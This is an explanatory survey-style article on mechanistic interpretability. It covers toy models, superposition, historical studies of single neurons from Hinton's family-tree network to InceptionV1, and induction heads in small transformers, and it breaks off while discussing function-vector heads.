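# Toy models in neural network interpretability, and what carries over to deep language models

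## What toy models, neurons and features are

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a toy model is a network, or a set of artificial data standing in for one, that is small or simple enough for a researcher to check completely. A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. An automatic training process sets the coefficients, called weights, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, and a large model has billions of unlabeled weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its weights and activations as well as its answers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that this work scales poorly to large models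 and often yields incomplete explanations. Many researchers therefore begin with something much smaller. It is still unclear how much of what they find holds in a language model with dozens of layers.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The description below largely follows Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

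A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token position. Every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. If h is the vector at the start of a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

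h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added to it.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones. It extracts some information from the vector at each of them, mixes this information in proportion to the attention each received, and adds the result to the current position's vector. In "Mary put the keys in her bag", a head could bring information about "Mary" to the position of "her".

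The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately, through a set of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the entries of the residual stream by its input weights, sums them, adds a constant and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The classic one is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is high. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by its activation and adds them to the residual stream. Many recent models use more elaborate versions of this step, but their neurons still have an input side and an output side.

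After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities for the next token.

Depth makes this hard to follow. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and each layer works on what the earlier ones have written to the residual stream. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions to hold their output.

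### Neurons, features and directions

The neuron is the obvious unit to try to interpret. If a neuron fired whenever the text contained the word "blue" and stayed near zero otherwise, and if changing its activation pushed the output towards or away from blue things, it would be reasonable to label it "blue". Such a neuron is called monosemantic. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting something subtle that cats and cars share, and found that it was not. The possible meanings multiply when polysemantic neurons connect. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible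 connections.

A neuron is supposed to represent one or several features, but no definition of "feature" satisfies everyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude properties nobody has noticed yet, such as chemical ones that a network may use to predict protein structure. Or it could be a property to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own. They adopt the third as a working definition, while admitting that it is slightly circular. In practice, most researchers mean a property of the input that the network represents, and they assume that the network represents it as a direction.

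Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its activations are a point in a plane, and represents two features: "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". The layer could give each feature its own neuron. It could also spread each feature over both neurons, with French as the direction (0.8, 0.6) and dogs as the direction (−0.6, 0.8). If the French feature then has strength 5 and the dog feature is absent, the activations are 4 and 3. (These are values before any ReLU, so they can be negative.) Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the French direction and adding the results gives the strength of the French feature: 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. The same operation with the dog direction gives −0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 0.

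| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for French | Reading for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Text about a dog | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| French text about a dog | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| English recipe, if the layer also represents "recipe" as (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 4 | −3 |

In the first two rows, neuron 2 rises for both French and dogs, so anyone studying it alone would call it polysemantic. Yet both features can still be read exactly, even when they occur together. The layer has rotated the one-feature-per-neuron arrangement by about 37 degrees, and rotating it back would restore two monosemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a 45-degree rotation, which changes what the neurons respond to but not the angle between the feature directions.

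The last row of the table differs because the layer now holds three features in two dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so an English recipe registers as fairly strong French. This error is called interference, and representing more features than there are dimensions, with such errors as a result, is called superposition. No rotation removes superposition, but a network can still gain from it if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because they then seldom interfere with each other.

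Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. If the features have only been rotated relative to the neurons, a researcher needs to find the right rotation. If they are in superposition, the researcher needs a list of directions longer than the list of neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into a few entries from a large dictionary, is meant to supply that list.

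There is no reason to expect features to line up with individual dimensions of the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting every weight matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But rotating the MLP activations would change the computation, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Researchers therefore say that the MLP layer has a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

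Once researchers have units they can interpret, they look for the connections between them. A circuit is a set of features, neurons or attention heads, along with the weights that connect them, that carries out one computation. For example, Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows.

### Three things called toy models

The term "toy model" comes from physics. The standard example is the Ising model of magnetism, which includes only interactions between neighbouring atoms and still produces the abrupt change from magnetic to non-magnetic at a critical temperature. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu applies the idea to AI. Physicists take their data from nature, but AI researchers can simplify the network, the data or both. Liu calls any setup a toy model unless both the network and the data are complex. Interpretability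 researchers use the term for three rather different objects.

Some toy models are small networks trained on invented data. In their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues generated inputs from a handful of made-up features, each with a chosen importance and a chosen probability of being absent, and trained a small network to compress five of them into two dimensions. Because they had created the features themselves, they could see exactly where the network placed each one in those two dimensions. Such an experiment can prove that something happens in a trained network under stated conditions, and can show which condition causes it, but it cannot show that a language model meets those conditions. Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

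Other toy models are tiny networks trained on text. The transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in 2021 had at most two layers and no MLP layers. Eldan and Li's *TinyStories* (2023) introduced a corpus of simple children's stories and found that models with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with a single layer, could learn from it to write fluent and consistent stories. These networks learn for themselves what is useful for predicting language, so a mechanism found in one is at least a mechanism that training on language can produce. But researchers who list a model's features have no independent list to check theirs against. Simple text also limits what there is to find. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) states that highly intricate circuits were not expected to form in its models, which were trained on the same stories.

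The remaining kind has no trained network to explain. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) chooses 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, switches them on and off at random according to set probabilities, and adds up the active ones. The sums serve as artificial activations for testing interpretability tools. The paper describes this as a lower-bound test, because a tool that fails on data built to satisfy its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing shows much less, because a real model's activations may not be sums of this kind. Artificial activations also can't show how a network computes, since no network produced them.

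### The case for toy models and the standard objection

The strongest reason to work with toy models is that researchers know the true features and can check whether a method finds them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Several types of autoencoder accounted for 67 to 73 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. On a language model, a researcher could have measured the variation accounted for, but not the share of features recovered, because the true features are unknown.

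Small models also take little compute to retrain, so a researcher can check whether a result was an accident of one training run. Some are simple enough to examine completely. For example, one can write the whole computation of a two-layer network without MLP layers as a sum of paths from input to output and examine every path. In a 96-layer model, a researcher has to choose which parts to examine and may miss something important in the rest.

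Liu reports a common objection that what works in a toy model may not work in a real one, or may work there for entirely different reasons. The second possibility is more troublesome, because matching behaviour would hide the difference. For example, given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, does this with several classes of attention heads working in succession. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a model trained only on that task does it with a single attention layer and a simpler circuit. The paper suggests that circuits in large models may be overly complex because those models must handle many tasks at once. That may well be right, but someone who knew only the small model would still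 have been wrong about how GPT-2 small does the task.

In reply, Liu suggests building a series of models between the toy model and the real one, changing one thing at a time and testing the finding at each step. A student he supervised had seen something odd in an image generator and reproduced it in a tiny network trained on two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu advised keeping the large network and cutting its training data to ten images. If a finding stops holding at some step, the researcher at least knows which change was responsible.

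Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several senses in which two models might have "the same" mechanism: their components might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training or connect to similar partners. A finding can carry over in one of these respects and not in another. Trott then examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs at each of four sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger ones. Their position varied considerably more than their timing. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which does not establish what they are for. The evidence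 that whole circuits carry over is more mixed. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports partial success in predicting a larger model's circuits from those of a smaller one. The predictions were best between models close in size, such as the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and got worse over larger gaps. This is a reason to test findings in progressively larger models rather than go straight from a toy to the largest model available.

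### Three kinds of evidence

To test a finding at each step, researchers need some agreement on what counts as evidence that a unit (a neuron, head or direction) does what they think it does. Most work on both toy and large models uses three kinds of evidence.

One way to study a unit is to find what makes it fire. Researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, or construct inputs for this purpose, and look for what they have in common. This method can miss things that the unit responds to only rarely or faintly.

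Another is which logits the unit's output raises or lowers, or which later units it feeds. These effects need not mirror what activates the unit. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) therefore tests a neuron's input and output sides separately. Different inputs activate different parts of what a neuron detects, but all parts of its output weights contribute every time it fires.

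The last is what changes when the unit is removed, which is called ablation. Researchers either set the activation to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. The experimenters took 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit left, and removed the neurons associated with the cell that the model was about to fill. The probability of that cell's correct digit fell by 0.59, and its logit fell by 11.4. The logit for the other cell changed by only 0.66. This is convincing because both cells were on the same board, so general damage to the model would have hurt both answers.

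Ablation can also mislead, because the rest of the network can compensate for what was removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studied neurons that contribute to a language model's verdict on whether a statement is true. Suppressing a central neuron caused others that had been idle, or had even pushed the opposite way, to support the verdict, and stronger suppression increased their support. Removing a unit can therefore have little effect even when that unit matters a great deal in the intact model.

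## Small networks and single neurons before transformers, 1986 to 2020

Researchers were interpreting networks one neuron at a time long before transformers existed. In early papers, they usually called a neuron a "hidden unit" because it sits between the input and the output. The networks were small at first, and the smallest is still one of the easiest to interpret.

### A network that learned two family trees

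In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) wanted to show that a network could find useful properties of people from only a list of who is related to whom. He drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, connect the people. This gives 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relation and a second person.

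The network receives the first two parts of a fact and has to supply the third. It has 24 input units for people and 12 for relations, and exactly one unit in each group is on. The person inputs feed a layer of six units, and the relation inputs feed six others. Both groups of six feed a central layer of 12 units. That layer feeds another layer of six, which feeds 24 outputs, one for each person. If the input is "Colin" and "aunt", the outputs for Colin's two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, should be above 0.8 and the others below 0.2. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts by back-propagation, a procedure that works out how each weight contributes to the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used the same network to demonstrate the procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

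The inputs don't show which people are similar, since each person has a separate input unit. But the network has to represent all 24 people with six units, so it represents each person as a pattern across those units. Six on-off units allow 64 patterns, enough to give each person an arbitrary one. Hinton's point was that arbitrary patterns are of little use for facts the network has not seen. If similar people have similar patterns, what the network learns about one of them carries over to the others.

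To see which patterns the network had learned, Hinton drew the weights. For each of the six person units he printed 24 rectangles, one per person, white for a positive weight and black for a negative one, with the area showing the size. The English people were in the top row, and each Italian counterpart was directly underneath. This picture contains nearly everything there is to know about a unit. Only one person input is on at a time, so the unit's activation for that person is

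y = 1 / (1 + e^−(w + b))

where w is the weight from that person's input and b is a constant. A large positive weight from Colin means that the unit is on for Colin.

Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so a person and their counterpart of the other nationality had very similar activation patterns. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network any of these properties. The two papers interpret only these three of the six units.

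Hinton was at first surprised that no person unit represented sex, one of the first distinctions a person would list. The task probably didn't require it. All twelve relations already fix the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), and one of the six relation units encoded only that. The sex of the first person adds nothing, since a couple's son is the same boy whichever parent the question names. Hinton expected that adding a relation like "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to represent the first person's sex too.

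Hinton trained the network twice from different random starting weights and tested it on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple association could not have produced these answers, because during training the first person in each test fact had never appeared with the correct answer. In every test case the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family tree, as one would expect if it used the same code for both families.

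Much of this readability came from the setup. The network had few units, the facts followed strict rules, and Hinton knew those rules before he examined the network. To make the weights easier to interpret, he also shrank each one by 0.2 per cent after every update, so that only weights that reduced the error stayed large. The shrinking also sometimes split one job between two near-identical units, because two units with half-size weights have a smaller sum of squares than one unit with full-size weights.

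Hinton's diagrams cover only the weights that come directly from named people and relations. A unit in the central layer takes its input from other hidden units, so one has to understand those first. Hinton suggested that such a unit could fire when the first person is old and the relation joins people of the same age, and then favor old people as the answer. He called this a micro-inference, but offered it as an illustration and did not identify a unit in the trained network that worked this way.

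### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, tried to interpret a network trained on a much less regular task. Their system, NETtalk, takes seven letters at a time as input and produces the sound of the middle one. English spelling has rules, but also exceptions such as "have", which does not rhyme with "gave" and "brave". The network they analyzed had 203 inputs, 80 hidden units, 26 outputs and 18,629 weights, and it pronounced 95 per cent of the letters correctly in a list of 1,000 common words.

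Sejnowski and Rosenberg recorded the activity of all 80 hidden units for every letter of every word. About 20 per cent, or roughly 16 units, were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious meaning, including one that responded only to vowels, but most "participated in more than one regularity". They gave no exact count. Their description sounds like polysemanticity, though the regularities that shared a unit may have been related.

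They had more success with the whole layer. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they computed the average activation of each of the 80 units, then grouped the resulting vectors by distance. Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowel pairings grouped mainly by letter, while similarity of sound mattered more among the consonants. Rotating a space doesn't change the distances within it, so this method can find structure even if the features don't line up with single units.

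Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the researchers could not match units across networks by the job they did. Yet the groupings were the same apart from some details. They concluded that researchers should look for stable properties in groups of units rather than in single units. This was early evidence that a catalog of neurons might apply to only one training run.

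### Cells that track quotation marks and sentiment

Interest in single units returned in the 2010s with recurrent networks, which read text one character at a time and carry a memory forward. In the most common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), the memory consists of cells, each holding one number. At every character the network updates each cell as follows:

new value = f × old value + i × g

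Here g is the candidate new content, and f and i are gates between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current character and its own state. If f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell keeps its value. A cell could therefore switch on at an opening quotation mark, hold its value, and switch off at the closing one. Weights that do this are easy to choose by hand, but it was unclear whether training on real text would produce them.

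Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found single cells that tracked recognizable features of text. They trained networks of one to three layers to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the source code of the Linux operating system, and colored the text by each cell's value. One cell started high on each new line and declined with every character, so it tracked the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if", and one rose with the indentation of the code. The quotation cell tracked a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100.

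The networks' predictions were consistent with this. They predicted closing brackets in the code much better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters, and did the same for line breaks in the novel, which came about every 70 characters. But Karpathy and colleagues did not remove the cells or change their values, so the evidence that the networks relied on these cells is indirect. The paper does not give the share of cells that were readable, though Karpathy informally estimated it elsewhere at about 5 per cent.

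The best-known readable unit of this period had stronger evidence behind it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single-layer recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training took a month and used no sentiment labels. They then trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from those units, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. One unit stood out among those the classifier relied on.

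On IMDB film reviews, a cutoff on this one unit separated positive from negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent, so this unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 while the network generated text, the reviews were positive. Fixing it at −1 made them negative, though some still contained a cheerful sentence.

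The unit therefore represents sentiment and affects the text the network generates. Neither test rules out that it also responds to other things, and neither gives information about the other 4,095 units. Radford and colleagues looked for one property, using labels for it, in a network trained only on reviews.

### InceptionV1 and the car among the dogs

The circuits project, which Olah and colleagues introduced in *Zoom In*, was far more ambitious. Its members spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and the weights between them. In a convolutional network, each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image.

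Their most thorough case was a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each of these neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. When the researchers generated an image to make one of the neurons fire as strongly as possible, the image filled with curves. The photographs and artificial drawings that activated it strongly contained curves at the expected angle, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. As they rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next in the family started.

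Olah and colleagues could also tell from the weights how the curve detectors worked. Each takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The weights from a simpler detector with the same orientation are positive along the path of a curve, so the neuron in effect detects a short piece of curve at each point, while weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. Neurons in later layers use the output to detect circles and spirals. As a final test, the researchers set all the weights of a replacement by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the original. None of the earlier studies had anything comparable. The researchers still allowed that a curve detector might occasionally respond to something other than a curve.

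They found curve detectors in several other image models too, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they called their evidence anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of simple features. It is still more encouraging than the NETtalk result, where no unit had a match in another network.

Other neurons could not be explained this way. Images generated to activate the cat-and-car neuron, for example, contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. A circuit elsewhere in the model suggested an explanation other than a failure to separate cats from cars.

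The car detector that InceptionV1 builds from wheels and windows is in a layer called mixed4c, and Olah and colleagues considered it monosemantic. The next layer has no such neuron. The weights from the car detector spread its signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so the network mixes "car" with something unrelated after already isolating it. The model has many dog neurons because it has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog.

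Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, because a car and a dog produce different patterns across the same neurons, which a later layer can tell apart as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are almost at right angles.

The circuit is good evidence that polysemantic neurons do not always result from a failure to separate concepts. It is weaker evidence of superposition in today's sense, because a layer could also spread its car feature across dog neurons by rotating its features, without having more features than neurons. Olah and colleagues did not count the layer's features, and wrote only that the purpose was "presumably" to save space. Testing their proposal required a setting where the number of features was known in advance.

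### Which neurons reached the page

The examples in all these studies are mostly neurons that somebody managed to read, and a large network can supply striking examples even if most of it is unreadable. At Karpathy's rate of 5 per cent, a layer of 512 cells would contain about 25 readable ones, more than enough to fill a figure. Olah and colleagues wrote that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable, but *Zoom In* supports this with experience and selected cases, not a count over a random sample.

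Researchers also choose which inputs to show for each neuron, and the strongest examples can hide its weaker responses. Gorton (2024) therefore sampled images from ten activation ranges, from near zero to the maximum, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Gorton also used a sparse autoencoder and found curve features at orientations that no single neuron covered, which studying individual neurons could not have shown.

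Selection can also make networks look less readable than they are, because a neuron may seem meaningless until somebody thinks of the right description. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other. These neurons turned out to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons in a current language model are much more readable than researchers came to assume after 2020.

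## Attention-only transformers and induction heads

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues trained small language models that contained only attention heads, because they had made little progress interpreting MLP layers. The neurons in those layers are nonlinear, so their weights can't simply be multiplied through to the output. Without them, almost the whole computation becomes a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output logits.

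### From word pairs to skip-trigrams

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers at all. It looks up a vector for the current token with an embedding matrix E and converts that vector into logits with an unembedding matrix U:

logits = U E t

Here t is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current token. The model has no information about any other position, so it can at best learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The same path exists in every larger transformer, because the original token vector stays in the residual stream. There it mostly covers word pairs that the other components miss.

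Adding a layer of attention heads changes U E into U (1 + heads) E. This multiplies out to U E + U (heads) E, just as a(1 + b)c equals ac + abc. Elhage and colleagues call this step "path expansion". The first term is the word-pair path again, and the second term adds one path for each head.

Two matrices determine what a head does. The query-key matrix, QK, determines where the head attends. For the current position i and a position j that it could attend to, the head computes

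score(i, j) = (E tᵢ)ᵀ · QK · (E tⱼ)

It exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives attention weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. The output-value matrix, OV, determines what happens to the prediction once the head attends to a token:

effect of position j on the logits at i = A(i, j) · U · OV · E tⱼ

Each head's path therefore links three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and a possible next one. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can separate the first token from the other two. In "keep … in mind", the QK matrix makes the head attend from "in" back to "keep", and the OV matrix makes "keep" raise the logit of "mind". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's table of OV effects has about 2.5 billion entries, but a researcher can search it for the largest ones. In one example, "Israel … K" raised the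 logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied tokens, by a summary measure of whether tokens raise their own logits. Some heads handled words that split into different tokens when there is no space in front. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". When the model reached "R", a head attended back to " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

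Reading the weights also exposed mistakes that the model was bound to make. The OV effect of "keep" is the same whatever the current token is, so a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables. They compared understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there are far too many entries for anyone to hold in their head.

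### What the skip-trigram tables leave out

However, a one-layer transformer is not equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams, in which each earlier token would contribute to the prediction independently of the others. Attention weights add up to 1, so a token that gets more attention leaves less for the rest. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a technical note and then set it aside.

It can matter a good deal. Suppose a text always takes one of four forms: "red left go yes", "blue right go yes", "red right go no" or "blue left go no". Knowing only the color, or only the side, leaves the answer at fifty-fifty. Let r, b, L and R be the amounts by which "red", "blue", "left" and "right" favor "yes" over "no" after "go". The four texts require

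r + L > 0 and b + R > 0, but r + R < 0 and b + L < 0

Adding the first pair gives r + b + L + R > 0, and adding the second pair gives r + b + L + R < 0, so no set of skip-trigrams can get all four right. A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" after "go" doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both sums.

Two attention heads in a single layer can answer "yes" or "no" to "left" and "right" by a rule that reverses with the color. When the color is red, the first head attends to the side and raises "yes" for "left" and "no" for "right". When the color is blue, it attends almost entirely to "blue" and writes nothing. The second head ignores the side when the color is red and applies the opposite rule when it is blue. The tables show that "left" raises "yes" in one head and "no" in the other, but a reader can't tell which entry matters without considering what else is in the text. So even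 in this very simple transformer, the weights are not quite enough without knowing which tokens tend to occur together.

### How an induction head works

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read a residual stream that already contains the output of the first layer's heads. That output can affect a later head's query, its keys or the information it moves, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In the two-layer model they analyzed, the important one was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which they named induction heads. If the current token has occurred before, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier occurrence and predicts that token again.

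Take the sequence A B C A, where the model should predict B.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match for a query of "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "the token before me was A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "the token before me was B" | no |
| 4 | A | "the token before me was C" | no |

In the first layer, the previous-token head writes into each position which token came just before it. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A, and compares it with what the previous-token head wrote. Because the comparison uses the preceding token, position 2 matches and position 1 does not, even though position 1 contains an A. The induction head therefore attends to position 2, and its OV matrix copies the token at that position, raising the logit of B. If nothing matches, the head attends to the first token of the text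 and has little effect.

This is an algorithm rather than a lookup table, since it works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of normal text could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. This explanation also requires the QK path through the previous-token head to match identical tokens, and the OV path to copy. When they checked the weights, all the induction heads scored near the maximum for both. A software bug had affected their measurement of how strongly heads compose, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit was therefore somewhat more complex than the four-token example, but the corrected measurement still showed its central connection.

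A single ordinary layer can't do this, because the key for position 2 would depend only on the token B and its position, not on the A before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned this intuition into a proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Suppose Alice holds k bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits. This becomes an induction task if each of her bits follows a marker, which is "?" only for the bit Bob wants, and the sequence ends with another "?". A transformer that solves the task will output Bob's bit. But in one layer, each head reduces all of Alice's tokens to a weighted average and a total weight, so she could send Bob those instead. Together, the heads must therefore be able to carry k bits.

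For a one-layer transformer to do the work of an induction head, the product of its number of heads, vector size and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector size can stay fixed while the precision grows only with the logarithm of the length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough for induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

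### Models from one layer to forty

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions, without any change to its weights. Induction heads clearly do some of this. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads do most of it, in models of every size. They studied 34 transformers, including small ones with one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and a larger series of up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

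Olsson and colleagues could not feasibly read the weights of the large models directly, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's logit (copying). They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

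In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly within roughly the first 5 billion tokens of training. The difference between the two losses rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the model came to give the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve. The one-layer models showed no abrupt change in in-context learning, formed no induction heads, and had no such bump in their loss curves.

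The changes in individual predictions fit the explanation. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Later theoretical work has begun to explain when induction heads emerge. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the text length.

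Two things that appear together need not cause each other, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every position with the key of the position before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. The change gives a head information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models with this change did go through the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

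The strongest evidence came from ablations. Removing induction heads from the small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of their in-context learning, as measured by the two losses. Ablations also showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but Olsson and colleagues were less sure that the heads account for most of it, because attention and MLP layers could be producing it jointly.

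"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for the large models. The evidence for those models is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together, and it comes from only about 15 snapshots of each training run, compared with 200 for the small models. The abrupt change during training might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then form alongside other kinds of composed heads, and a large model has room for many more of those.

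Olsson and colleagues found heads in the 40-layer model that did more than copy. One attended from words in a French or German sentence to the corresponding words in an earlier translation. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens. These examples make it plausible that induction heads can support more abstract learning, but they are a few chosen heads and don't show how much such heads contribute overall.

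After the abrupt change, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had about the same in-context learning score. Larger models predicted every token better, but gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Larger models are usually much better at picking up a task from examples in a prompt, so the similar scores are puzzling and a reason to be suspicious of the measure.

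### Heads that carry the task

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested in-context learning directly by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples to obscure the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

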